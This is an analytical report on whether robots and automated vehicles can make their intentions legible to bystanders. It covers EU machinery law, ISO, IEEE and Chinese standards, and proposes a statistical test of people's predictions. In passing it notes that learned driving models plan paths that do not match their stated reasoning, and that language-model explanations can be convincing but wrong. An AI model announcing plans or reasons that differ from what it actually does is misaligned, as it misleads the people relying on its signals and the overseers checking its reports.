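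Surveys suggest how pedestrians' behaviour could change around automated vehicles. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a survey of 493 people in Australia about crossing the road in risky situations. They were more willing to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones, reported less risk and trusted the automated vehicles more. In another survey, of 589 people in China, those who trusted automated vehicles more were also more willing to cross in front of them. Both surveys recorded what people said they would do, and their trust is not necessarily too high. If automated cars stop more reliably than human drivers, stepping out sooner could be reasonable. Trust becomes overtrust when people extend it to conditions in which the cars stop less reliably, or when they step out too late for any vehicle to brake.

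Researchers can now look for such changes in recordings of real traffic. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026) models how pedestrians change speed from moment to moment while crossing away from junctions in front of approaching automated vehicles. This method can capture a hesitation too brief for the pedestrian to remember, but it can't show whether she hesitated because she misread the car, distrusted it or was looking at her phone.

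Collision records also don't include what other drivers expected. Rothenbücher and colleagues cite 2015 figures from Google, whose self-driving cars had been in five minor accidents in 200,000 miles, nearly ten times the national average for collisions that damage only property. The researchers suggest that such cars may cause minor accidents by driving in unusual ways, even when they obey the law. Other drivers might well misread a car that brakes where a human would not. But five accidents are very few, and drivers of ordinary cars often don't report minor collisions, so their recorded rate is too low.

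It is hard to find incidents in which investigators have documented that someone misread a machine's intent. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. To call that a misreading, an investigator would need evidence that the child had seen the car and expected it to stop. If the child ran into the road without looking, the child had no belief about the car's intent, and a better display would not have helped. Vehicle logs can record when the car detected someone and when it braked, but only the people involved can report what they expected, and young children may not be able to.

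Near misses would be more useful than collisions because there are more of them, but pedestrians rarely report them and the company usually holds the recording. Even with the recording, an outsider might not recognise a misreading. Suppose a woman steps out because she wrongly believes a car has already detected her, and she gets across because it detects her a second later and brakes. On video, she looks the same as someone who judged the car correctly. Interviews straight after a hard stop, like those at the Stanford crosswalk, could distinguish the two cases if operators told researchers where and when the stops occurred.

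## What laws and standards ask robots to communicate

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will require companies that sell certain autonomous machines in the EU to design them to signal to their operators what the machines are about to do. This comes close to requiring legibility by law. Most other rules on what robots communicate require them to identify themselves as robots, warn people of danger, or avoid fostering false attachment.

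### Explaining planned actions to operators

Section 1.1.6 of the Regulation's Annex III, on ergonomics, requires manufacturers to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, for instance by leaving enough room for their bodies and not letting the machine set the pace of work. Point (g) requires them, "where relevant", to adapt certain machines to respond to people appropriately, through means such as words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. Such a machine must also communicate its planned actions comprehensibly to operators, including "what it is going to do and why". The manufacturer can choose how, so a light, a spoken sentence or a leaning movement might all be acceptable.

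Point (g) covers only machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The Regulation's definitions don't explain this phrase. A robot that keeps learning in the customer's building clearly fits. It is less clear whether a learned policy that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes also fits, because its behaviour came from training but no longer evolves. An arm run by a conventional planner, like HERB in the tea experiment, probably wouldn't be covered, although people can find its movements just as hard to interpret.

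Point (g) requires the communication to be comprehensible but doesn't say that it has to be accurate. Another section of the annex does require that people who remotely supervise autonomous mobile machines receive information giving them a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation. Learned models can't be relied on to carry out the plans they announce, since driving models often plan paths that don't match their written reasoning. The drafters of point (g) may have assumed that a machine would do what it announced. A regulator could argue that a false announcement doesn't communicate the planned action at all. This seems the better reading, but enforcing it would require comparing the robot's announcements with its movements.

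The duty applies only where the machine presents the corresponding hazard. If an objective cannot be met given the state of the art, the manufacturer need only come as close to it as possible.

The Regulation replaces a directive from 2006, and dealers can still sell machines that manufacturers put on the market under the directive before the changeover. The EU has amended the Regulation once, through Regulation (EU) 2024/2748, which concerns goods needed in a crisis and does not change point (g).

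Several of the machines people meet most often are outside its scope. It excludes machines designed for military or police use and motor vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle approval rules, which include driverless cars. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on electrical or radio equipment already cover them. A robot that clears a kitchen table might count as such an appliance, and its owner would then have no right under point (g) to know what it was about to pick up.

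### What the Regulation requires for bystanders

An operator, in the Regulation's terms, is anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. An exposed person is anyone wholly or partly inside a zone where the machine puts their health or safety at risk. A pedestrian who passes a delivery robot is at most an exposed person, and so is a warehouse worker who pushes her own cart past a humanoid. Manufacturers therefore don't have to make the robot's plans comprehensible to either of them. (Read literally, the pedestrian would become an operator if she pushed a stuck robot free, because she would then be moving it.)

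The other half of point (g), on responding appropriately, refers to "people" rather than operators, so it might cover bystanders. However, the section's stated aim is to reduce strain on operators, so a manufacturer could argue that its duties extend only to them.

What exposed persons do get is warnings, in particular circumstances:

- If the operator can't check that the danger zone is empty and the controls don't block a start while someone is inside, the machine must first give a sound or light signal, early enough for people to get away or stop it. For mobile machines, this applies only to reversing.
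- An unsupervised machine must give a sound or light signal if a fault could endanger people.
- A remote-controlled machine that could hit or crush someone must either signal its movements or protect people in another way.
- A machine with particularly hazardous movements must carry signs that warn people not to approach while it is working.

As their main safeguard, autonomous mobile machines must work in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect nearby people and obstacles, or both. No provision specifically requires such a machine to show a person that it has detected her, or which side it will pass on. The general duty to warn of risks that remain after other precautions could fill this gap, but only if the manufacturer's own risk assessment treated a misread movement as a risk.

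These choices follow from the order in which the European Union requires manufacturers to deal with hazards. They must first remove the hazard by design, then guard against whatever remains, and only then inform people about it. The order makes sense, but it gives manufacturers little reason to find out how often people misread a robot that brakes reliably.

The EU's AI Act might have added stricter duties, but the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules (Ståhl and Romani, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, 2026). The European Commission now has until August 2028 to write AI-specific safeguards into the Machinery Regulation instead. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval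 of the changes at the end of June.

Ståhl and Romani illustrate their concern with a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver gets no warning that explains the failure, and neither she nor a safety representative has a record showing what went wrong. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this concern. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, manufacturers must make it possible to record how safety software reaches its decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. But the only stated purpose of these records is to prove conformity when a national authority requests them. Neither the driver nor a researcher studying near misses would have a right to see them.

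### Safety standards for robots

The Regulation sets objectives, and companies usually use technical standards to meet them. Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, one covering the robot and the other the complete installation. The 2025 edition incorporates an earlier specification for robots that work beside people without a fence. Such a robot can slow down or stop before anyone gets too close, or the installer can limit its force so that contact stays below set limits for each part of the body. The standard's requirements for indicators mainly concern the machine's state, such as whether it is running automatically or has a fault. It treats predictability mostly as an absence of surprises. For example, the robot must not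 start unexpectedly or exceed 250 millimetres a second in the reduced-speed mode for manual control. Engineers can check these requirements without testing whether people can predict where the arm will move.

ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, which include mobile servants, machines that assist a person's movements, and machines that carry people. It is more relevant to bystanders because it lists people's lack of awareness of a robot as a separate hazard. A quiet robot can come up behind someone who doesn't know it is there. A sound or light can alert that person, but it doesn't show which way the robot will go. ISO has put to ballot a revision that would extend the standard to service robots more generally.

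Neither standard was written with two-legged robots in mind. In 2025 ISO took up a project for them, ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that must balance actively and is still in development. Since cutting the power could topple a standing humanoid, the standard has to define other safe states, and reaching one may involve a conspicuous movement like Digit 5's crouch. If the drafters consider only whether that movement prevents a fall, they will choose a signal for thousands of workers without asking any of them how they interpret it.

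*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies were about physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards or social and ethical questions.

### Standards for transparency and social signals

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, is more directly about communication. It identifies several groups who need to understand a system, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For each group, it defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) up to 5. For users, a manual is enough for level 1. At higher levels, users can ask the system why it has just done something and, higher still, what it would do in a situation they describe. At the highest level,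 the system continuously explains its behaviour and adapts the explanation to the user's needs.

An assessor can decide whether a robot reaches a given level by checking that it has the required function. This makes the standard easy to apply, but the check doesn't measure whether people understand the robot's explanations or whether those explanations match what it does. A robot could in principle score well even if its users consistently mispredicted its behaviour. The upper levels are also designed for conversation, and someone with four seconds to get past a robot in a corridor won't stop to ask it questions.

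A newer group, HRI4Humanoids, is working on the implicit signals. It is using a survey of experts, *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, to gather material for standard terms and technical specifications. The survey divides social behaviour into seven categories: distance, touch, gaze, pointing, body movement (including posture and facial expression), sound, and timing. The work is at an early stage, and the group is still asking respondents whether they agree with ISO's definition of a humanoid as a robot with a body, head and limbs, "looking and moving like a human".

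Shared terms would be useful, since Pascher and colleagues found that the field uses even "intent" inconsistently. Specifications are riskier. The group invites experts on how humans interact with one another, who could tell a designer how long a humanoid should look at someone to seem aware of her. If the specification doesn't also require the robot to have detected her, it will help manufacturers build robots that convincingly appear aware of people they haven't detected.

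HRI4Humanoids' definition of its subject excludes robot dogs, robotic desk lamps and one-armed wheeled robots, which together supply most of the evidence on how people read robots.

### China's proposals on identity and attachment

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethical design. None is in force. MIIT's notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invites comments from 3 to 9 December on whether the proposed projects should go ahead.

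周 and 张 (2026) describe the planned ethics standard in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. A humanoid would have to indicate continuously that it is a robot while it is switched on. Manufacturers would have to limit excessive emotional companionship, and their robots could not induce users to become emotionally dependent. Users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact beforehand and could switch off the robot's emotional mode with one click. The standard is aimed at robots in close contact with people, for instance in home care, elderly care and childcare.

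Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard. The other eight cover areas such as electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, sensitive personal data and data recording.

Two days earlier, China's science ministry had issued ethics guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. According to *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (温, 2026), the guidelines also call for an easily recognised mark of identity, and developers may not hide a robot's non-human nature or imitate a human so closely that people are misled. Developers of companion robots should assess the risk that users will become attached and find it hard to stop using them, and should build in a way to end the relationship. They may not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment.

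The EU's AI Act also requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

Identity rules are meant to stop people from mistaking a robot for a human, which hardly anyone does with today's robots. The students who followed the robot dog's wrong advice knew that it was a machine, so a notice reading "I am a robot" would have given them no new information. Such a notice would matter more on a humanoid with realistic skin, or for a patient with dementia.

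The rules on attachment come closer to addressing overtrust but don't fully cover it, because people can overtrust a machine after ten minutes, without needing its company or expecting to see it again. The sad face and apology that raised trust in the brick-carrying robot would probably not count as inducing dependence.

The one-click switch creates a practical problem because the same movement can convey both feeling and intention. If a care robot turns its head towards a patient before reaching across her, the turn may seem affectionate, but it also shows her where the arm is about to go. If a manufacturer put all expressive movement into the "emotional mode", the robot would be harder to predict whenever someone switched that mode off. The drafters could avoid this by requiring signals about the robot's next action to stay on when the mode is off.

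MIIT had already set out a broader plan in August. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) describes the plan, a draft guideline open for comment until 23 September that includes standards for terminology, interfaces, testing, safety and ethics. The draft also proposes common methods for grading what humanoids can do. Grades might help people judge how much to trust a robot if each grade applied to a particular task and people near the robot could see it. A single overall grade could do harm, because people might assume that a robot that earned it by carrying boxes was also qualified to lift a patient.

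### Which duties an inspector can measure

| Duty | Example | What an inspector could measure | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what you are | Continuous notice in China's proposed standard | Whether the notice stays on | Whether people notice it |
| Say what you will do | Point (g) of the Machinery Regulation | Whether the robot has a way to announce its plans | Whether people understand it correctly |
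| Warn of danger | Sound and light signals in the Machinery Regulation | Loudness, brightness and timing | Whether people know what the warning refers to |
| Do not foster false attachment | One-click switch in China's proposed standard | Whether the switch works | How much companionship is excessive |

Warnings have the most developed tests. ISO 7731, a standard for danger sounds, generally calls for a signal at least 15 decibels above the background noise, which anyone with a sound-level meter can check. The Machinery Regulation also requires warning devices to be "unambiguous", which is much harder to verify. Online viewers often misread Spot's lights, and the Regulation doesn't specify how many people must understand a signal before it counts as unambiguous.

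An inspector can easily check a notice or a switch. An auditor can partly check the ban on optimising for attachment by reading a model's training objective. But a company might train its robot to maximise customer satisfaction and produce attachment without naming it as a goal.

The duty to communicate planned actions has the weakest test of the four, although a misunderstanding about a robot's next movement can injure someone within a second. Point (g) sets no figure and no test procedure, such as showing people the robot and asking what it will do next. Other parts of the same annex do give figures. Wire ropes for lifting should generally hold five times their maximum working load, and manufacturers must state a machine's noise level at the workstation if it exceeds 70 decibels.

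Manufacturers also have an incentive not to treat such signals as safety equipment. The Regulation sets special assessment procedures for self-evolving machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions, which are functions meant to reduce a risk and whose failure could increase it. A robot's learned gestures could come under these procedures if the company relies on them to prevent collisions, but probably won't if it describes them as a courtesy, even though people in the robot's path will rely on them just as much.

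## Whether legibility can be a testable safety requirement

The EU's duty to communicate planned actions has no pass mark. Lawmakers or a standards committee could supply one by requiring a minimum share of people to predict a robot's next action correctly. The case for such a requirement rests on five claims:

1. People avoid harm partly by predicting what a robot will do.
2. Legible behaviour improves their predictions.
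3. The improvement survives distraction, odd viewpoints and people who are new to robots.
4. A laboratory can measure it as a pass or a fail.
5. Requiring it creates no risk larger than the one it removes.

Nobody appears to have published the argument in this form. The assessment, test design and calculations below are original, except where they draw on a named source.

### Whether the claims hold

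Road accidents provide the best evidence that wrong predictions lead to injuries. *External human–machine interfaces* (De Winter and Dodou, 2022) cites an analysis of 56 crashes at European intersections involving pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for instance by assuming that the driver had seen them and would make room. These vehicles had human drivers, and some of the errors were about timing rather than the driver's intentions. No comparable count appears to exist for robots, but someone who knows which way a robot will turn can almost certainly avoid it more easily.

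Whether legible behaviour improves predictions depends on the signal and the scene. Text greatly improved predictions for viewers of Spot, while exaggerated reaches did no better than straight ones when there were many cups on the table. De Winter and Dodou describe a study in which 1,104 people watched animated clips of a car that drifted sideways in its lane to show that it was about to stop. Drifting towards the pedestrian made people slightly more likely to expect a stop, but few understood the movement as a signal. Many thought that the car was avoiding them, or that a driver or the hardware had made an error. A regulator would therefore have to test each signal rather than approve legible motion as a category.

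The evidence is weakest for people who are distracted, badly placed or new to robots. Distracted walkers in the corridor still changed speed less abruptly around one of the signalling robots, but perhaps only because it made more room. In a street study that de Winter and Dodou cite, pedestrians in busy traffic often didn't notice a light strip on a car. Even in a simulator, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, had to brighten a car's light band because people in pilot tests sometimes missed it while waiting at the kerb for that car. Because a signal may not work in such conditions, the test for a legibility requirement has to include them.

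Pass-or-fail tests of understanding already exist for safety symbols. The *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991) cites a draft American standard that recommended at least 85% correct answers and no more than 5% "critical confusions". ISO 9186-1 (ISO, 2014) is a similar method for measuring whether people understand a graphical symbol without explanatory text.

Unlike a symbol on a wall, a robot's movements change with its surroundings. Rossi, Coppola and colleagues note that existing criteria for legible behaviour usually depend on context and are hard to assess in a general way. The *Humanoids 2025 Workshop* (2025) still listed how to measure the quality of human-robot interaction as an open question. A pass can therefore apply only to a particular robot and software version, in the scenarios and with the kinds of people that the laboratory tested.

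A legibility requirement can create a larger risk unless it comes with further conditions. Kaleefathullah and colleagues told 60 people that a lit band on a car meant it was giving way, then had them cross a virtual road in a room-sized simulator. For 36 trials, the light was never wrong. In the next trial, the band lit up when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at about 48 kilometres an hour, fast enough to reach the pedestrian in under three seconds. Thirty-five percent of participants walked onto the road. Participants had almost never done so in earlier trials when the car didn't stop and showed no light.

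The researchers excluded seven people who repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't stopping, so the result doesn't come from the most reckless participants. It may overstate what people would do on a real road, because the simulated car couldn't hurt them. But it shows that a reliable signal can lead people to ignore the car's motion, which they would otherwise have used to stay safe. A law that requires clear signals therefore also has to limit how often those signals are false.

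### Three forms the requirement could take

A standard could prescribe the signals themselves, as traffic law prescribes indicators for cars. Inspectors could check them easily, and people would have to learn only one set of signals for all makes of robot. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, suggest that standards may need to define what lights mean. Their report, written for an IEEE study group, also advises manufacturers to start building in capabilities such as communication lights before the standards are finished.

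Choosing the signals would be difficult. De Winter and Dodou cite a survey that had found 70 designs for signals on automated vehicles by mid-2019. They also point out that ISO's 2018 guidance recommends only that the look of a visual signal be consistent with existing vehicle interfaces. Even a signal with the prescribed colour and brightness can misrepresent what the vehicle intends to do.

A standard could let manufacturers choose their own signals and require a minimum share of untrained people to predict the robot's next action correctly. Prather and Keller call for "minimum performance thresholds" for how humanoids communicate, and for test methods to check them. Such a threshold would measure whether people understand the robot, so a robot without any lights could pass if its motion were clear enough. The drawback is that manufacturers could pass with conflicting signals. A double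 flash might mean "after you" on one robot and "coming through" on another, and both could pass if each participant saw only one of them.

Neither of these approaches ensures that signals are true. To ensure this, a standard could require the robot's software to compute every signal from the plan it is executing, and to withdraw the signal when the plan changes or fails. This would rule out a nod generated by a language model that has no information about what the arm is doing. An inspector could test compliance without recruiting participants, by changing the robot's plan or triggering a fault and measuring how long the old signal stays on.

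No published standard appears to contain this rule, but part of it has a precedent. *Standardized Test Procedure for External Human–Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles* (Kaß, Schoch and colleagues, 2020) points out that when a car's automation hands control back to its driver in the middle of an encounter, other road users need to understand that the car's earlier signal may no longer be valid.

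The rule has several practical difficulties:

- People can easily miss a light going out. Withdrawing a "giving way" signal would need a noticeable signal of its own, such as a sound, and ideally the robot would stop too.
- A robot that replans twenty times a second, like the one in the corridor, could switch its signal back and forth too quickly to read. It should signal a side only if it will keep to that side for a minimum time, say two seconds, unless safety requires a change.
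- Some learned policies have no explicit plan, only a short sequence of upcoming motor commands. If the sequence covers half a second, the rule would allow only half a second of warning, which is too little for most people to react.
- A signal can match the plan while the plan rests on a mistake, such as a misidentified object.

The best requirement would combine all three. Every signal should follow the plan, and every robot should have to meet a performance threshold. Standards should prescribe signals only for the few messages that people most need to recognise on any robot, such as "moving off" and "giving way".

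### A sketch of the test

Kaß and colleagues have published the most complete procedure for testing such signals, though it is for cars. Participants walk, cycle or drive in a simulator and meet an automated vehicle in several situations where neither has the right of way. In some trials, the screen goes blank before the vehicle acts, and the experimenter asks what it will do next. At least 85% of the answers must be correct in each situation. In other trials, participants see the whole encounter, and nobody may come within a metre of a vehicle that isn't giving way.

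The procedure needs changes to measure what a bystander would understand. Before the scored trials begin, participants encounter every situation in a learning period, and the experimenter tells them that the study is about signals. The 85% therefore measures how well people read signals after some practice, which suits cars they will meet every day. It is also based on normal visibility. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) suggests basic training in "humanoid literacy" for users, but lists bystanders separately as people exposed to robots without having opted in. A test for bystanders should score their first encounter with a robot, before anyone has explained its signals.

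Test scenarios should cover the robot's ordinary movements, such as starting from rest, reversing, turning across someone's path and meeting a person head-on. Some should include a second person, because a signal meant for one pedestrian can mislead another. Others should show the robot from behind, from wheelchair height or in low sun. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard, 2021) argues that the 2014 standard for personal care robots lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. It identifies crowds, social norms and people's misbehaviour as features of public spaces that affect safety. The test should therefore include a crowded pavement and someone who deliberately blocks the robot.

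ARRNet's *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025) tests whether a farm robot detects people. The tester records the distance, angle, lighting and occlusion in every trial, and reports detection rates for each scenario as well as overall. A legibility test could record the same conditions, along with whether the person read the robot correctly, and report the results in the same way. The scenario rates would then show if nobody could read the robot from behind, even when the overall rate was good.

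Participants should include children, older people, people with impaired sight or hearing, and people busy with a phone. Each group should have to pass separately, because a display is useless to a blind pedestrian however well everyone else reads it. Prather and Keller recommend using as many channels as possible for this reason. In Cohen and colleagues' study, a second matching signal didn't make viewers more accurate, but those viewers could presumably all perceive the first one. A second channel mainly helps people who can't perceive the first. Children could take part in a simulator or behind a barrier, so that a wrong answer never puts them in front of a moving robot.

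The laboratory should block the participant's view while a correct reading would still be useful. If a pedestrian needs two seconds to notice a signal, decide and move, and the robot travels at 1.4 metres a second, she must be able to read the signal when the robot is still 2.8 metres away. With a real robot, glasses that turn opaque could replace the blank screen.

De Winter and Dodou describe a further set of trials, in virtual reality, in which participants showed what they believed by holding down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. Someone who holds the button while the robot is about to move off is wrong and confident enough to act. The button is therefore a more useful measure of dangerous confidence than a rating from 1 to 7.

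Finally, the laboratory should show participants a false signal after a run of true ones, and another false signal later, as in the experiment by Kaleefathullah and colleagues. It would count how many people rely on each false signal. It should also make the signal fail completely, to find out whether people go back to watching the robot's motion or take a dark display as permission to go.

### Weighting errors by harm

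If a pedestrian thinks a robot is giving way when it is about to go, she may step in front of it. If she makes the opposite mistake, she waits a few seconds. A single accuracy figure gives these errors equal weight. In the following invented example, a laboratory runs equal numbers of trials in which the robot goes and in which it gives way.

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes, person expects it to give way | 1% | 6% |
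| Robot gives way, person expects it to go | 12% | 3% |
| Overall accuracy | 93.5% | 95.5% |

Signal B is more accurate overall, but six times as many people would step in front of the robot as with signal A. If one dangerous error counted as much as 20 needless waits, signal A would score 32 penalty points per 100 trials of each type and signal B would score 123.

The weight of 20 is arbitrary, and a weighted total would let a manufacturer offset dangerous errors by reducing harmless ones. Separate limits are safer, and the draft symbol standard used them by requiring 85% correct answers and also capping critical confusions. The rate of dangerous errors should be calculated only from trials in which the robot goes, because a manufacturer could otherwise lower it by adding easy trials in which the robot gives way. Needless waiting should also have a limit, because people who can't tell when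 a robot is giving way may walk into the road to get around it.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose that a share p of the population would read a signal correctly. The chance that n independently chosen people all read it correctly is pⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true share is at least p, the test needs enough people that a worse signal would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect result:

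pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(p)

For p = 0.9, this gives 28.4, so the test needs 29 people. The table also shows how many people the test needs if it allows one misreading.

| Share shown to read the robot correctly | Participants, no misreadings | Participants, one misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Kaß and colleagues use nearly the same arithmetic for their distance criterion. They follow a code of practice under which 20 out of 20 participants must pass to support the conclusion that 85% of the population would.

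These tests are strict. A robot that 95% of people read correctly would pass the 29-person test less than a quarter of the time, because at least one person would usually misread it. Larger tests that allow a few errors are fairer to manufacturers but cost more.

The participants also have to be independent. Ten answers from one person can't be counted as answers from ten people, because someone who misunderstands a signal once will probably misunderstand it again. Each person can also have only one first encounter with a robot, so testing first encounters in eight scenarios with five groups of people would take 1,160 participants to show 90%, and 11,960 to show 99%.

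Even the higher figures leave many errors. If a delivery robot passes 1,000 people a day, a 90% success rate means 100 misreadings a day, and a 99.9% rate means one. Most would be harmless because the robot would brake or the person would notice in time. But if legibility were the only protection, every confident misreading at close range could injure someone.

Engineers commonly design the safety stops of industrial robots to have less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. A robot that passed 100 people an hour would pass 100 million people in a million hours. A laboratory would need to test about 300 million participants without a single error to show that fewer than one in 100 million people would misread the robot. Engineers can estimate the reliability of a stop from failure data for its components, but no such data exist for people's interpretations. A legibility test can therefore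 show that a signal is worth having, but not that it is safe to rely on alone.

### Legibility and physical safeguards

Stopping, speed limits and separation distances protect people whatever they believe about the robot. The usual calculation of a safe distance assumes that a person keeps walking towards the machine at 1.6 metres a second. If a robot moving at 1 metre a second takes half a second to detect the person and another half-second to brake, the person covers 1.6 metres in that time and the robot covers 0.75. The robot therefore has to start reacting when the person is at least 2.35 metres away, plus a margin for measurement errors. A shorter distance would be enough if the person understood the robot's signal and stopped, but the designer can't count on that, because the person might be looking the other way or be too young to understand it.

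Passing a legibility test shouldn't allow a robot to travel faster or closer to people. If it did, the people who misread the robot would be in more danger than before the test existed.

Legibility is most valuable when a physical safeguard fails. If a robot's sensors miss a pedestrian, it won't brake for her, but if its signals follow its plan, it will still signal that it is about to move off, and she can get out of the way. However, a light that means "I have seen you" depends on detection. If the robot mistakes a poster for a pedestrian, the light may come on and reassure a real pedestrian whom the robot has missed. Prather and Keller say that it will be critical to define how to validate the reliability of human detection. A manufacturer should have to validate this reliability before it fits any signal that implies detection.

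Legibility can also help when stopping is dangerous, as it can be for a humanoid that has to balance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". If a humanoid must sit or step sideways to reach a safe position, people nearby need to know where it will go, although no signal can keep it from falling.

Safety tests for robots in public places currently concentrate on physical protection. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports that researchers discussing safety tests for a park-cleaning robot focused on collision risk, impact force and safe stopping. A legibility test could follow these, but a robot that fails any of the physical tests shouldn't be allowed near the public, however easy it is to read.

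### Objections to a legibility requirement

Manufacturers will design their robots to pass the test. This does little harm if the test resembles real encounters, and a laboratory can make the test harder to exploit by choosing scenarios at random from a large pool. Kaß and colleagues had 864 combinations of situation, speed and type of road user before they removed the implausible ones. A manufacturer might still make its robot move very slowly during the test, so the laboratory should use the settings that customers will get and record how long the robot takes to do its work.

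Software updates are a more serious problem because retraining a learned policy can change its behaviour in situations its developers never meant to alter. After each update, the manufacturer could replay the approved scenarios in simulation and compare the robot's paths, signals and timing with those of the version that passed. Changes beyond a set limit would trigger a new test with people. Legibility scores could help flag such changes, but they match human guesses too loosely to replace the participants. A company could afford to repeat a 29-person test several times a year, but probably not one with 2,995 people.

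Conventions also differ between cultures. Prather and Keller note that in some cultures it may be acceptable for a robot to touch someone to get through a crowd, while in others people may expect it to ask first. A raised hand might look like a request in one country and an announcement in another. ISO's symbol test has a section on combining results from different countries, but an average can hide a low score in one country. If 99% of people understand a signal in each of two countries and 84% do in a third, the average is 94%, so the robot should have to pass in every country where it is sold.

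Signals can slow a robot down, as legible assistance did in the joystick experiment. But lights and speech needn't change the robot's path, and a pedestrian who understands a robot sooner may hesitate less. In the button experiment, people felt safe to cross earlier when a signal came on before the car started to brake. A fair comparison would count both the robot's time and the pedestrian's. A robot shouldn't have to exaggerate when its next action is already obvious.

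The hardest objection to answer is that clear signals may make people trust a robot too much. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, earlier studies found that legible motion can increase people's trust, comfort and sense of safety. But legible motion doesn't improve the robot's sensors or brakes. Mazzola and colleagues argue that trust is justified only if a robot both communicates its intentions and interprets human behaviour accurately. They also warn that explanations from language models can be convincing but wrong. Signals should therefore show only the robot's next action, and shouldn't suggest that it is careful or friendly.

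People can't be expected to correct their own overtrust after one bad experience. Trust fell after the false signal in the crossing experiment, but Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trust recovered as soon as the display worked properly again. Quick recovery is reasonable if the fault was a rare accident, but if it is likely to recur, people will soon be relying on a defective signal again. The robot should therefore keep the signal off until someone has found and fixed the cause.
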